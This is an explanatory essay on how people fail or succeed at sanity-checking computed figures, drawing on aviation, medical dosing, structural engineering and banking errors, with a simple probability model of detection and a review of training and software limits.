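The captain noticed that the take-off speeds from the program were about 20 knots lower than those suggested by the flight computer, which had the correct weight. He and the co-pilot decided that refuelling was probably disturbing the fuel sensors, and they turned to other tasks. When they came back, the suggested speeds had disappeared, because the flight computer couldn't calculate them for an aircraft that heavy with so little flap. The crew tried and failed to bring them back, then entered their own speeds. Because the computer accepted these, they assumed all was well.

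The flap setting was also odd. The relief pilot who had calculated 340 tonnes expected the captain to call for flaps 15 and was surprised to hear flaps 5. He told himself that the freighter had a different combination of body and engines from the 777s he had in mind, and said nothing.

The aircraft barely climbed after the co-pilot raised the nose. The same relief pilot called for full thrust, and the aircraft crossed the far end of the runway at about 170 feet. The co-pilot found the error when he looked at his program again during the climb.

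The BEA points out that crews at another airline had entered weights 100 tonnes too low for Boeing 777s in 2009 and 2013. In both cases, one pilot had said the wrong weight aloud and the other had used it, so comparing their calculations was a poor check because both started from the same number.

### Thirty-nine pills in San Francisco

A nurse at a San Francisco hospital also had doubts that turned out to be right. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* describes how Brooke Levitt, who had worked there for ten months, had to give 39 antibiotic pills to a 16-year-old, Pablo Garcia. This seemed a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the computer confirmed a dose of 39. Levitt wondered whether Garcia was in a research study, and gave him the pills, which half filled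 a cup. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Levitt knew roughly how many pills people take at once, so she found 39 strange without needing to calculate anything. Her reasonableness check worked, and more practice in estimation would not have improved it.

The scan then gave Levitt a reason to ignore her doubt about the dose. Scanning a pill can confirm that it is the drug ordered for the patient and show how much the order calls for. But Levitt doubted the order itself, so the scan only showed her the same number again. A pharmacist or doctor who looked at the dose afresh could have given her independent evidence.

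Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, interviewed Levitt and wrote a book prompted by the case. He says people defer to technology because they have got used to its "being righter than we are". That explanation would fit Reys's good estimators and the relief pilot, who trusted the program's flap setting over his own expectation.

All three people with doubts noticed the clash and then accepted the first innocent explanation that would let them carry on. Looking for an innocent explanation is sensible, and Ganssle did the same when he wondered whether a current had carried the swimmer from Havana. But he then calculated how much a current could have helped. The Paris pilots could have tested their explanation with even less effort. As BEA notes, refuelling makes an aircraft heavier and so raises the speeds it needs, which could only widen the gap that worried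 the captain. Levitt could have looked for a research study in Garcia's records or asked someone.

### Knowing the right size without thinking of it

The captain at Paris couldn't explain how he had missed the error. He told investigators that V2, the lowest safe speed for the initial climb if an engine fails, should have been about 180 knots for that day's weight. The correct figure was 179, and he had accepted 156. The co-pilot also said he knew roughly which speeds went with which weights. BEA concluded that the pilots knew the orders of magnitude but hadn't recalled them while preparing the flight.

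This is the clearest official statement that people can have the skill and not use it, but it relies on what the pilots said afterwards, when they knew what had gone wrong. Nobody had asked the captain for the right speed beforehand, and it would have been easier to name once he had learned that 156 knots was too slow.

BEA gives three reasons why the pilots might not have used what they knew. The first is that they saw the same weight in too many forms. Documents and screens called it take-off weight, gross weight or planned weight, sometimes in kilograms and sometimes in tonnes, and also showed other weights that left out the fuel or included only the cargo. The final load sheet, for example, gave 341,465 kilograms. Pilots who handle this many versions may copy and match the digits without thinking of them as the weight of an aircraft.

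The second reason is that the airline's procedures contained many simple comparisons. Pilots checked that two programs gave the same result and that the speeds they had entered matched the speeds they had calculated. Each comparison can catch a typing slip, but not a wrong number that has been copied into both places. No step required anyone to ask whether 243 tonnes made sense for a nearly full freighter. A crew could carefully complete every comparison and feel they had checked the weight thoroughly.

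The third is trust in the systems. BEA calls the crew's confidence in the calculations "blind" and links it to their loss of control over how the figures were produced. The Melbourne pilots said they felt "out of the loop" when they used the laptop.

Research on pilots supports these explanations. ATSB cites a simulator study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) in which pilots looked at the relevant instrument but didn't understand what its reading implied, so making people look at a number isn't enough. ATSB also cites a study in which Thomas and colleagues watched airline crews at work in 2004 and found that the crews detected fewer than half of their own errors. Checklists and similar defences caught only 0.8%. These were errors of every kind, many of them probably trivial, but the result helps to explain how a mistake can go unnoticed through four or five checks. It is also consistent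 with the 2010 review's conclusion that experts are as susceptible to automation bias as novices.

### How optimised calculations blur reference values

BEA adds that pilots become less familiar with orders of magnitude as airlines make more use of precise calculations to optimise take-offs. The remark comes from a 2008 study that the Laboratoire d'Anthropologie Appliquée, a French research group, carried out for the agency. The researchers reviewed twelve accidents and incidents from 1990 to 2006 and watched crews prepare for ordinary flights. Pilots told them that knowing roughly what the figures should be was their main protection against serious errors.

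Optimisation could weaken this knowledge even in attentive pilots. If crews always used the same flap setting and full thrust, the same weight would give much the same speeds each time, and pilots would come to remember them. An optimising program selects the flaps and thrust to suit the runway and the weather, so the speeds for a given weight vary between flights. At Air France, flaps 5 had become the most common setting for the 777 freighter, so it didn't alarm the captain.

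Physics makes a wrong weight even harder to notice from the speeds. Lift grows with the square of an aircraft's speed, so the speed it needs grows only with the square root of its weight. At Paris the weight was 29% too low, but V2 was only 13% too low, partly because the program had also chosen a smaller flap setting, which requires a higher speed. A pilot used to speeds that vary by about 10% has little reason to question 156 knots.

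Practice could reverse skill erosion, but practising mental arithmetic won't tell pilots what speed to expect when speeds vary from flight to flight and there is no single figure to remember. Airlines would have to give them a rough table of speeds by weight and flap setting, or some other guide to what is normal.

The explanation works less well for the weight. Optimisation doesn't change what a loaded 777 weighs, and the Paris crew had talked about how close they were to the limit. They may have been unable to tell that 156 knots was wrong, but they knew enough to reject 243 tonnes. The same flight therefore offers some support for both views, since the reference value for speed had become unclear, while the one for weight was clear but nobody used it.

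The evidence for a decline is the weaker of the two. The 2008 researchers relied on observation and pilots' own accounts, and BEA reports no test of what pilots knew before their airlines introduced optimised calculations. An airline could test its current pilots by entering a false weight in a simulator session without telling them, then asking them afterwards to write down the speeds for the true weight. Pilots who had accepted the false figures but wrote down roughly the right speeds would have the knowledge but not be using it. The airline would have to ask before telling them about the error, to avoid the problem with the Paris captain's statement.

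### The errors that people caught

Investigators learn about a wrong weight mainly when every check has failed. If the captain at Paris had noticed that 243 tonnes couldn't be right and retyped the weight, the flight would have left normally and BEA would have had nothing to investigate. Accident reports therefore consist almost entirely of cases in which people either lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

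The 2008 study provides some evidence on the other cases. It found that errors in take-off data were common and that pilots generally caught them, either by following procedures or by methods of their own such as mental arithmetic. So at least some pilots were still making rough estimates without being told to, decades after calculators became common. The study doesn't give the share of errors caught, which matters a great deal. If crews make 1,000 gross errors and catch 990, the skill is in good shape, even though investigators could still write many reports about the other ten.

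The ATSB counted at least one serious event of this kind a year over the two decades to 2009. In the worst, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, killing all seven people on board. The bureau says the true number may be higher, because it knew only of events that had been reported or investigated. Some crews may have taken off from a long runway using a wrong weight in their calculations and never noticed.

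The San Francisco case has the same limitation. Wachter wrote about Levitt because the dose was extraordinary, and people seldom write about a nurse who questions an odd dose and gets it corrected.

The accidents also can't show that people have become worse at noticing errors. Before laptops, pilots worked out their speeds from printed charts and tables. ATSB notes that this took more steps and so gave more chances for mistakes, whereas errors with a laptop mostly come from typing in the wrong data or misreading the result. If pilots made 100 gross errors with charts and caught 95, but made 20 with laptops and caught 16, the share caught would fall from 95% to 80%, but the number reaching the runway would also fall, from five to four.

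## Which errors a rough estimate catches, and where software limits do better

The take-off weight that the Air France pilots used at Paris was 29% too low. A misplaced decimal point makes a drug dose ten times too high or too low. Someone who estimates fairly well will almost always notice a tenfold error but will usually miss one of 29%. A simple model shows how much the chances of noticing the two errors differ and what would reduce that difference.

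### A model of the check

Suppose an engineer makes a rough estimate of every result and questions the result if the two differ by more than a certain factor. In logarithms to base 10, she flags a result when

|log₁₀(result ÷ estimate)| > t

The threshold, t, is the largest gap she will tolerate. At t = 0.30, she questions any result more than double her estimate or less than half of it, because the logarithm of 2 is about 0.30 and the logarithm of ½ is about −0.30.

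Her estimates aren't exact either. If their base-10 logarithms follow a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true answer, with a standard deviation of 0.15, about two-thirds of her estimates would be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. She raises a false alarm when a result is correct but her estimate is out by more than a factor of 2. That is two standard deviations, so it would happen with about 5% of correct results.

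She would almost never miss a result that is ten times too high, because her own estimate would have to be at least five times too high. But if the result is 243 tonnes when it should be 343, she will question it only if she estimated more than 486 tonnes, which happens about 16% of the time.

Someone whose estimates have a scatter of 0.05 (a factor of 1.12) can set the threshold at 0.10 (a factor of 1.26) and still question only 5% of correct results. They will question a result of 243 tonnes if their estimate is above about 306 tonnes, which will happen 84% of the time.

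| Size of the error | Caught with scatter 0.15, threshold 0.30 | Caught with scatter 0.05, threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times too high or too low | 9% | 48% |
| 1.41 times (243 tonnes for 343) | 16% | 84% |
| 2 times | 50% | over 99% |
| 3 times | 88% | over 99% |
| 10 times | over 99% | over 99% |

To make her estimates more precise, the engineer could improve her arithmetic or her reference values. If the errors from the two are independent, the squares of their scatters add up to the square of the total scatter. Suppose her total scatter of 0.15 comes from 0.05 in her rounding and 0.14 in her reference values. If she made her arithmetic perfect and lowered her threshold to match, her chance of catching the wrong weight would rise only from 16% to 18%. Halving the scatter in her reference values instead would raise it to 40%.

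So precise reference values matter more than arithmetic, at least when the arithmetic is as easy as adding the fuel's weight to the aircraft's. Arithmetic matters more when people multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, which Ganor-Stern's participants often got wrong.

False alarms limit how strict a check can be. If one result in 1,000 is grossly wrong, an engineer who questions 5% of correct results will have about 50 false alarms for each real error, and she may well stop checking. If she cares only about tenfold errors, she can raise the threshold to 0.50, a factor of about 3. She will still catch more than 99.9% of them, and fewer than one correct result in 1,000 will cause a false alarm. But she will then have almost no chance of noticing that 243 tonnes is wrong.

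All these figures are best cases, because the model assumes that people always estimate and always act when their estimate clashes with the result. In the model, an engineer with a scatter of 0.15 would catch almost every error as large as getting 3.45 instead of 0.45, yet most of LaCour and colleagues' students accepted 3.45. They must have been very poor at estimating with decimals, or else most of them didn't estimate.

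### Tenfold doses

In *Tenfold medication errors* (2012), Doherty and Donnell studied five years of voluntary incident reports at a children's hospital. Of the 6,643 medication reports, 252 described tenfold errors, most often with morphine. Staff had miscalculated doses, misplaced decimal points and confused zeros. In 22 of the 252 reports, the error had harmed a patient.

In Wales, Tse and Tuthill asked children's doctors and hospital pharmacists to report monthly any dosing error of at least tenfold, whether too high or too low. From July 2017 to June 2019 they found 50 cases, 43 of them overdoses. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, the rate was 4.6 errors a year for every 100,000 children, and almost a quarter of the errors caused moderate or severe harm. Underdoses may be just as common but less likely to be noticed, since a child who gets too little of a drug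 may just take longer to recover.

Some tenfold errors still harmed children, although the model predicts that people will notice nearly all of them. The Pharmaceutical Journal suggests that such an error may not look odd because children's doses vary so much, whereas most adults take the same dose of a common drug, such as 1 gram of paracetamol.

A nurse might know only one typical dose for children, on a ward where patients weigh from 3 to 60 kilograms. If their weights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, her estimates will have a scatter of almost 0.4, a factor of about 2.4. To keep false alarms near 5%, she would have to accept anything within a factor of about 5.6, and she would miss about a quarter of tenfold overdoses. If she also knew the usual dose per kilogram, she could do an easy multiplication by the child's weight and would miss almost none.

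Staff may catch only a small share of wrong doses, counting errors of every size. *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes a review of 1,762 chemotherapy orders for 181 children at a hospital in Mexico, where staff had intercepted only 3.7% of the wrong doses. The model would predict this if most of the errors were small. The researchers searched the records themselves, so they could find errors that nobody had noticed at the time, whereas Doherty and Donnell relied on staff reports. Staff can't report an error they miss, so the children's hospital may have had more tenfold errors than the 252 in its database.

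### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil and gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while builders were lowering it into the water so that they could float the deck over it. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps where their walls met. Water filled the gaps and pressed on the walls until one gave way.

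The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. One of these forces is shear, which tends to slice through a wall near its supports. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use such programs, gives the error in the shear force as about 45%, or a factor of 1.8. The engineer with a scatter of 0.15 would catch an error of that size only about 39% of the time.

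For this wall, though, engineers could estimate the force with a short sum instead of relying on a general sense of size. The water pressed evenly along the wall, so each end carried half the load. In NAFEMS's simplified version, the wall is 5 metres wide. It failed at a depth of about 65 metres, where the water pressed on each square metre with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. A strip of wall one metre high therefore carried 3,250 kilonewtons, or about 1,600 at each end. An analysis that underestimated the force by 45% would have given about 900. Anyone who had done this sum could have seen the mistake, but the original designers apparently didn't.

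Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain how such a large project could miss such a simple check. The design firm had hired two of them to study the failure. The firm's software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of load, then listed the critical places for engineers to check by hand. It underestimated the shear in the wall and overestimated the wall's strength, so it left the ends of the wall off the list. The engineers checked only the listed places, so they did not check the ends of the wall.

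Correcting the shear might not have been enough. The wall needed to hold back 105 metres of water to have the intended safety margin, and according to the strength formulas, it would fail at 120 metres. If that figure assumed the correct shear, an engineer who found the right force but trusted the formulas could still have approved the wall. But he would have seen that it was one of the most heavily loaded places and might have added steel. The wall failed only 5 metres short of the planned depth, and Collins and colleagues calculate that extending the steel links a little higher would have let it withstand about 20 more metres of water.

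The platform's expensive and very formal quality assurance didn't find the errors either. Better software could have found them, since the University of Toronto's program predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run. But the owners were losing perhaps $1 million a day in gas production and couldn't wait for engineers to correct the old programs. The designers worked out the replacement by hand with methods from the slide-rule era, and finished before the new computer results arrived. Builders successfully joined the replacement to the deck in April 1993.

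### The Hartford arena roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center arena in Connecticut collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had gone home. The roof was a steel frame, 300 feet by 360, with an unusual, money-saving design, and its engineers had relied on a computer analysis to show that the design was safe.

In *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, Martin and Delatte (2001) describe the errors investigators found. The engineers had assumed the frame weighed 18 pounds per square foot, but it weighed 23. Some bars along the edges of the roof were overloaded by 852%, so they carried nearly ten times the load they should have. Others were overloaded by 213% or 72%.

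A rough estimate would have exposed the nearly tenfold error only if the engineer had known how the bars were braced. The design called for braces every 15 feet, but the bars at the edges effectively had them only every 30. The force needed to buckle a slender bar falls with the square of its unsupported length, so these bars had about a quarter of the expected strength. A hand estimate using 15 feet would have repeated the mistake. The computer model also left out the intermediate braces, so it couldn't show that they were inadequate.

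The roof itself provided a better check. After workers raised the frame, its measured sag was twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers said they expected differences between theory and reality. A subcontractor then had to cut and remake supports because the outside panels wouldn't fit the distorted frame. When a member of the public later told the engineers that the roof looked unsafe, they again said it was fine.

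The engineers could have tested their explanation as easily as the Paris pilots could have tested theirs. A frame like this sags roughly in proportion to its load, so the extra weight of the steel would have made it sag about 28% more than predicted. It sagged 100% more, so something else had to be wrong. Like the good estimators in Reys's experiment, the engineers believed the computer even though they had a figure that contradicted it.

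### Three mistakes in finance

Some financial errors are so large that even a very rough estimate would reveal them. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader did check the size of the order. The program should have multiplied the quantity by the price, but the price feed wasn't working, so the program used −1 instead. The trader saw −58,000,000, the number they expected, and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the true total. In a later window, the trader clicked "OK" to confirm an order for about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

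Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a separate system that tracked the bank's positions. They expected the bank's exposure to shares to have risen by about $1.1 billion, but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly, and cancelled the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and European markets had briefly fallen. The trader knew from the start how big the position should be, but used that knowledge only when a screen displayed the position.

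The bitcoin exchange Bithumb made a similar mistake on 6 February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* reports the Bank of Korea's account of it. An employee paying out prizes worth 620,000 won (about $400) selected bitcoin as the unit and paid out 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won. Customers sold 1,788 of them before the exchange stopped trading in the mistaken payments, and the price of bitcoin on Bithumb briefly fell from 98 million won to 81 million.

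At both firms, the person saw the digits they expected, but the digits stood for the wrong thing. Checking 58,000,000 or 620,000 against the instruction would not have caught the error. A rough estimate of the order's value would have caught the first, and noticing that a few hundred dollars in prizes can't be hundreds of thousands of bitcoin would have caught the second.

Citigroup made its other well-known mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The amount was more than 500 times what Citigroup was worth. Two employees missed the error, and a third noticed it 90 minutes after it had gone through. According to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025), an employee had used a back-up screen whose amount field was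 pre-filled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete.

No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that its controls would have stopped such a payment. The first two employees probably either didn't consider whether $81 trillion was reasonable or assumed that someone else had. The bank recorded ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, so people and systems were catching errors that large about once a month.

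### Hard limits and warnings

A software limit still applies when people are tired or assume that someone else has checked. Citigroup's 2022 order allows an unusually direct comparison between limits that traders could override and limits that they couldn't. Its trading program produced 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. Without scrolling down, the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, so those warnings stopped nothing. The limits that the trader couldn't override stopped 58 of the 349 share orders, worth $248 billion, or 56% of the total value.

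The rest got through because the London desk had no firm limit on the size of a whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident, and the bank added it there eleven days after the incident. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, Britain's banking regulator, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

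Even a good limit has to be loose, because the bank sometimes needs to place very large orders. A limit of $4 billion is almost 70 times the $58 million that the trader intended. If the trader had typed $1.7 billion, about 30 times too much, the order would have passed. A person who knew the intended amount could have caught an error of a factor of two or three. A fixed limit works best against errors so large that they would be wrong in any circumstances, and these also do the most damage when nobody is checking the orders.

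Software limits can be much stricter when the system has more information about the case. If a hospital's system has a baby's weight, it can compare the dose with the usual range per kilogram rather than a maximum for all children. That range is the precise reference value that the nurse who knew only one typical dose lacked.

*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* is the only trial here that separates the effects of dose warnings by who saw them, and the effects were modest. It describes a system in Iran that warned staff about doses for 158 newborn babies. The warnings intercepted errors at a rate of 4.5% when doctors entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did. Overall, errors fell by about the same amount in both periods, so more interceptions didn't necessarily mean safer care. The nurses may have been readier to act on a warning, or may have made more mistakes for the system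 to catch.

The hospital in Doherty and Donnell's study also had computer systems that could have caught errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* recommends automatic alerts for doses outside the usual range, but notes that the computers in this study often let tenfold errors through. A hospital that relies on such alerts needs to know which drugs have limits and whether staff can dismiss the alerts.

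Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident. The change would have reduced false alarms in 2020, but during the incident it meant the system suspended only eight orders because of price movements.

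People who monitor alerts can be as inattentive as people who receive them. The desk watching Citigroup's orders that morning was covering for absent colleagues. It got 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't pass them on. While prices fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why. A separate team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

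### Monitoring a take-off

Aircraft systems can check a take-off weight against figures that are more precise than anyone's memory. At Paris, the pilots' performance program had 243 tonnes and the flight computer had 343. Software could have compared the two and warned the crew, but BEA found that the aircraft had no such warning. The software could have ignored ordinary differences of several tonnes and still caught one of 100 tonnes.

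This comparison would not catch a wrong weight if the crew had typed it into both systems. Sensors that weigh the aircraft on the ground would still catch the error, because their figure doesn't depend on what anyone typed.

A third kind of system monitors acceleration during take-off. With the same thrust, a heavier aircraft gains speed more slowly. The freighter weighed 1.41 times what the pilots had entered, so it should have accelerated about 29% more slowly than expected, ignoring drag and friction. Pilots would find this hard to feel, because they use different amounts of thrust on different days. A computer with a thrust reading can calculate the expected acceleration and compare it with the real one. It has to do this while the crew can still stop on the runway, and a false alarm could make them abandon a safe take-off at high speed.

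BEA notes that more than 15 years of studies and accident investigations had pointed towards these technical solutions and shown the limits of relying on crews. Working groups in the United States, Europe and Canada had examined the solutions. But when BEA published its findings, regulators had done little to get the most effective systems into service, and the Boeing 777 still had no system that could prevent this kind of error. Europe's regulator had given priority to strengthening procedures and training, which it expected to bring benefits sooner. That was a reasonable way to get some protection quickly, but the Paris crew had completed several procedures without finding the mistake.

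### Checks that share an input

Even a precise check is almost worthless if the same error affects the result and the estimate equally. In the model, if an error makes both ten times too high, their ratio doesn't change, so the chance of flagging the result falls to about 5%, the same as for a correct one.

This happened to the Citigroup trader, whose check multiplied the mistyped number by −1 and displayed it again, and to the Paris pilots, whose two programs gave matching results because both had the wrong weight. It would also have happened to any Hartford engineer who assumed braces every 15 feet. The barcode scan in San Francisco could only repeat the order for 39 pills.

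Automatic dose calculation has the same weakness. Patient Safety Solutions warns that a wrong weight in a child's record will make every calculation based on it wrong. If someone records a baby's weight as 32 kilograms instead of 3.2, the program will calculate ten times the right dose. That dose will pass a limit set in milligrams per kilogram, because the limit is calculated from the same wrong weight. A nurse who looks at the baby can estimate the weight independently and reject 32 kilograms without knowing anything about the drug.

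After the Bithumb error, South Korea's Financial Services Commission inspected five exchanges. Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their internal records with the bitcoin they actually held only once every 24 hours. The commission told exchanges to do this every five minutes and to automatically block any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. The amount of bitcoin held is an independent check on the records, because typing a number into Bithumb's records couldn't create any bitcoin. But the comparison can detect a mistaken payment only after it has happened, while the block could prevent it if the plan has the right unit.

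Bithumb had an automatic system for detecting suspicious transactions, but it didn't work properly that evening. An employee noticed the error about 20 minutes later while looking at a test account.

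## Training and procedures that keep the skill in use

The crews at Melbourne and Paris worked through several checks without asking whether the weight made sense. Engineers, airlines, hospitals and auditors have all tried to make that question part of routine work. They have tested a few of their methods but recommend many others only because they seem sensible.

### How structural engineers find errors

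Hanson interviewed his 35 engineers to learn how people spot errors, so that he could teach others to do it. In his first count (*Quick Methods*, 2006), he sorted 67 errors the engineers remembered and 20 common problems by how someone had found them or would find them. In 23 of the 87 cases, engineers compared two results, such as a hand calculation and a computer's. In 22 they relied on experience of earlier projects, in 7 on a rule of thumb, and in 5 on picturing how the loads travel down to the foundations. Another 14 errors were found only during or after construction.

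In *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2021) analysed 145 pieces of information from interviews. He argues that schools and firms can teach comparison, rules of thumb and visualisation, which together account for 35 of the cases, whereas experience takes years to gain. His counts aren't success rates, because nobody can recall an error that no one found, but they suggest that comparing results is at least as useful as long experience. Hanson wants training to draw heavily on comparison, and he wants designers to share responsibility for finding errors instead of leaving it to reviewers.

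From the interviews, Hanson drew up ten questions for engineers to ask about a finished analysis or design.

| Question | What the engineer compares |
|---|---|
| Does the structure bend as expected? | The program's picture of the loaded frame with the shape she had in mind |
| Are the bending moments where they should be? | The program's diagrams with her expectation of where beams bend up or down |
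| Does the building weigh about the right amount? | The total upward force at the supports with her own estimate of the weight |
| Do the sideways forces balance? | The total sideways force at the supports with the wind or earthquake load applied |
| Do any beams sag too much? | The largest sag with the project's limit, for example 1 inch for a 30-foot beam |
| Why is this beam a different size? | One beam with its neighbours |
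| Is the beam deep enough? | Its depth in inches with half the span in feet for steel, or two-thirds for timber or reinforced concrete |
| Can sideways loads reach the foundations? | Each connection along the route with the force it must pass on |
| Do the connections match the model? | The drawings with what she told the program |
| Are the main members a normal size? | The design with drawings of similar buildings |

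The questions about depth and sag would have helped Huston's examination candidates. A sag of 72 inches, for example, is 72 times the limit in the table.

The questions differ in how much they depend on the program. If an engineer enters a tenth of the real wind load, the sideways forces will still balance, because the program calculates the forces at the supports from the load she typed. Adding up the building's weight is a better check if she estimates it from the drawings. If a building has a floor and a roof of 6,000 square feet each, and each square foot weighs or carries about 100 pounds, the supports should push up with about 1.2 million pounds. If the program gives 600,000, its total probably omits a whole level.

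Jones (2021), in *Error Checking and the Black Box*, recommends similar checks and suggests doing the rough calculations before running the software, so that the engineer knows roughly what to expect. He also explains how to read a picture of the bent structure. Where a continuous beam passes over a support in the middle, it should form a smooth curve like an upside-down U. A sharp upside-down V means that the engineer has accidentally modelled two separate beams meeting at a hinge. An engineer can spot this mistake without estimating any numbers. Jones bases his advice on his own experience and reports no test of it.

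### Teaching students to judge results

Hanson taught these methods for 14 years in two courses, one compulsory for civil engineers and one for students who wanted to specialise in structures. To test his teaching, he gave students the multiple-choice test he had used with practising engineers, and marked both their answers and their reasons.

Hanson reports that students in both courses narrowed the gap with the engineers in picking answers and did even better at justifying them. In justifying answers, students in the compulsory course were almost as good as the engineers, and those in the elective were better than the engineers. He gives no scores in this account, so the size of the gain is unclear.

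The difference between picking and justifying may come from the test, because Hanson taught his students to explain their reasoning in a particular way and then marked their explanations. An engineer with 20 years of experience might recognise a bad answer immediately but write a poor justification. The students in the elective had also chosen to specialise, so they may already have been keener or better at the subject.

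Even so, this is the best evidence that people can learn in a course, rather than over a career, to recognise an unreasonable result. It doesn't show that they keep doing it, because Hanson doesn't report how many errors his students caught in their later jobs.

Many engineering students don't get this training. Solnosky (2026), in *To Teach, To Leverage or To Exclude*, surveyed 16 American university teachers and 35 practising engineers. About 60% of the teachers said their programmes didn't teach approximate methods for quickly checking an analysis. About 64% taught students to compare hand calculations with software results, while 97% of the engineers thought programmes should. The survey was small, and most of the engineers had graduated from the university where Solnosky teaches.

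The survey also found that about 91% of teachers who set work using software had students use it to check their hand calculations. This is a sensible way to learn a method, because students find out at once whether they have made a mistake. But they also learn to trust the computer's result over their own. After four years, a student will have used the computer to find hundreds of her own mistakes and may never have found one in its results. Teachers could balance this by occasionally giving students a faulty model and asking them to find the fault by hand. Solnosky recommends that students guess or approximate an answer before doing any analysis, by hand or by computer, but didn't test the idea.

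### Courses in rough estimation

Some universities teach estimation as a separate subject. Sanjoy Mahajan's course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covered problems from the fuel efficiency of airplanes to how high animals jump. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008), students learned to split problems into manageable parts, look for quantities that stay the same, and ignore details that hardly matter.

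The first of these, which Mahajan calls divide and conquer, lets people estimate quantities they could not guess directly. For example, few people know how much fuel a country's cars burn in a year. But someone might guess that the country has 30 million cars, that each travels 12,000 kilometres a year, and that each uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres. Multiplying these gives about 25 billion litres.

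Splitting the problem also helps because some of the errors cancel. If the errors are independent, some guesses will probably be too high and others too low. When each of the three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the typical error of their product is a factor of about 2, calculated with logarithms as in the model of the engineer's estimates. If all three guesses were too high by a factor of 1.5, the answer would be too high by a factor of 3.4. A direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

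The course also supplied reference values. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Singing Logarithms and Physical Constants* includes a sheet of constants for quick calculations and a method of working out logarithms from musical intervals. Students could work together and use other sources, but Mahajan asked them not to look up an answer until they had solved the problem or tried hard. They received the solutions when they handed in a copy of their work on the due date, so they committed to an answer before finding out how good it was.

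No controlled study appears to have tested whether the course made people better estimators. Mahajan marked the work only for reasonable effort, so the grades can't show whether students improved. A university could find out fairly cheaply by giving Linder's questions about batteries and bicyclists to students who took the course and to similar students who didn't, at the end of the course and again a year later.

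### Reasonableness checks for pilots

In 2018 a committee advising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, asked it to tell airlines to train pilots in reasonableness checks. The FAA's *Reasonableness Checks of Information Automation Systems* (2018) contains the proposal, with examples from real flights.

In one incident, an overnight software update caused an airline's planning computers to calculate fuel as if aircraft would cruise on a single engine. All the fuel figures for several morning flights were much too low, but they agreed with each other. Several crews confirmed that the fuel in the tanks matched the plan, as the procedure required, and took off. They realised the problem in flight and had to divert for more fuel.

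A pilot could have caught the error with one multiplication. An aircraft that burns about 6,000 pounds of fuel an hour needs at least 15,000 pounds for a two-and-a-half-hour flight. If the plan lists only 10,000, the fuel will run out after about an hour and 40 minutes.

Many rough estimates would miss this error because it is only a factor of 1.5. In the model, someone whose estimates have a scatter of 0.15 would question the plan about 20% of the time, compared with about 94% for someone with a scatter of 0.05. The check works well because a crew who fly the same type of aircraft every day can know its hourly fuel use quite precisely. Take-off speeds are harder to remember because they depend on the flap setting as well as the weight.

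The committee still recommends checking take-off speeds. On several small regional jets, an automatic message reset the pilots' passenger and cargo entries to zero, so the computer calculated speeds for an aircraft 10,800 pounds lighter than the real one. If the loaded jet weighed 50,000 pounds and needed 140 knots, the computer would have given about 124 knots. A crew who knew that a full aircraft normally needs at least 140 knots could have rejected that figure, but some crews only checked that the speeds matched in two places.

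Another check uses the rule that an aircraft needs about 3 nautical miles to descend 1,000 feet. To descend from 35,000 feet to 11,000, it should start about 72 miles out. If the flight computer's calculation includes a headwind that isn't there, the descent will start too late, and the aircraft may reach the next point on its route too high. Pilots who do the sum can see that the computer's starting point is too close.

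The committee also considered what a pilot should do after finding a discrepancy. At the gate, there is time to look for more information. There may not be enough time close to the start of a descent, so the committee suggests a simpler and more cautious choice, such as descending earlier. In either case, flying the aircraft comes first. Advice like this could have helped the Paris crew, who noticed that their speeds disagreed but settled on an explanation without testing it.

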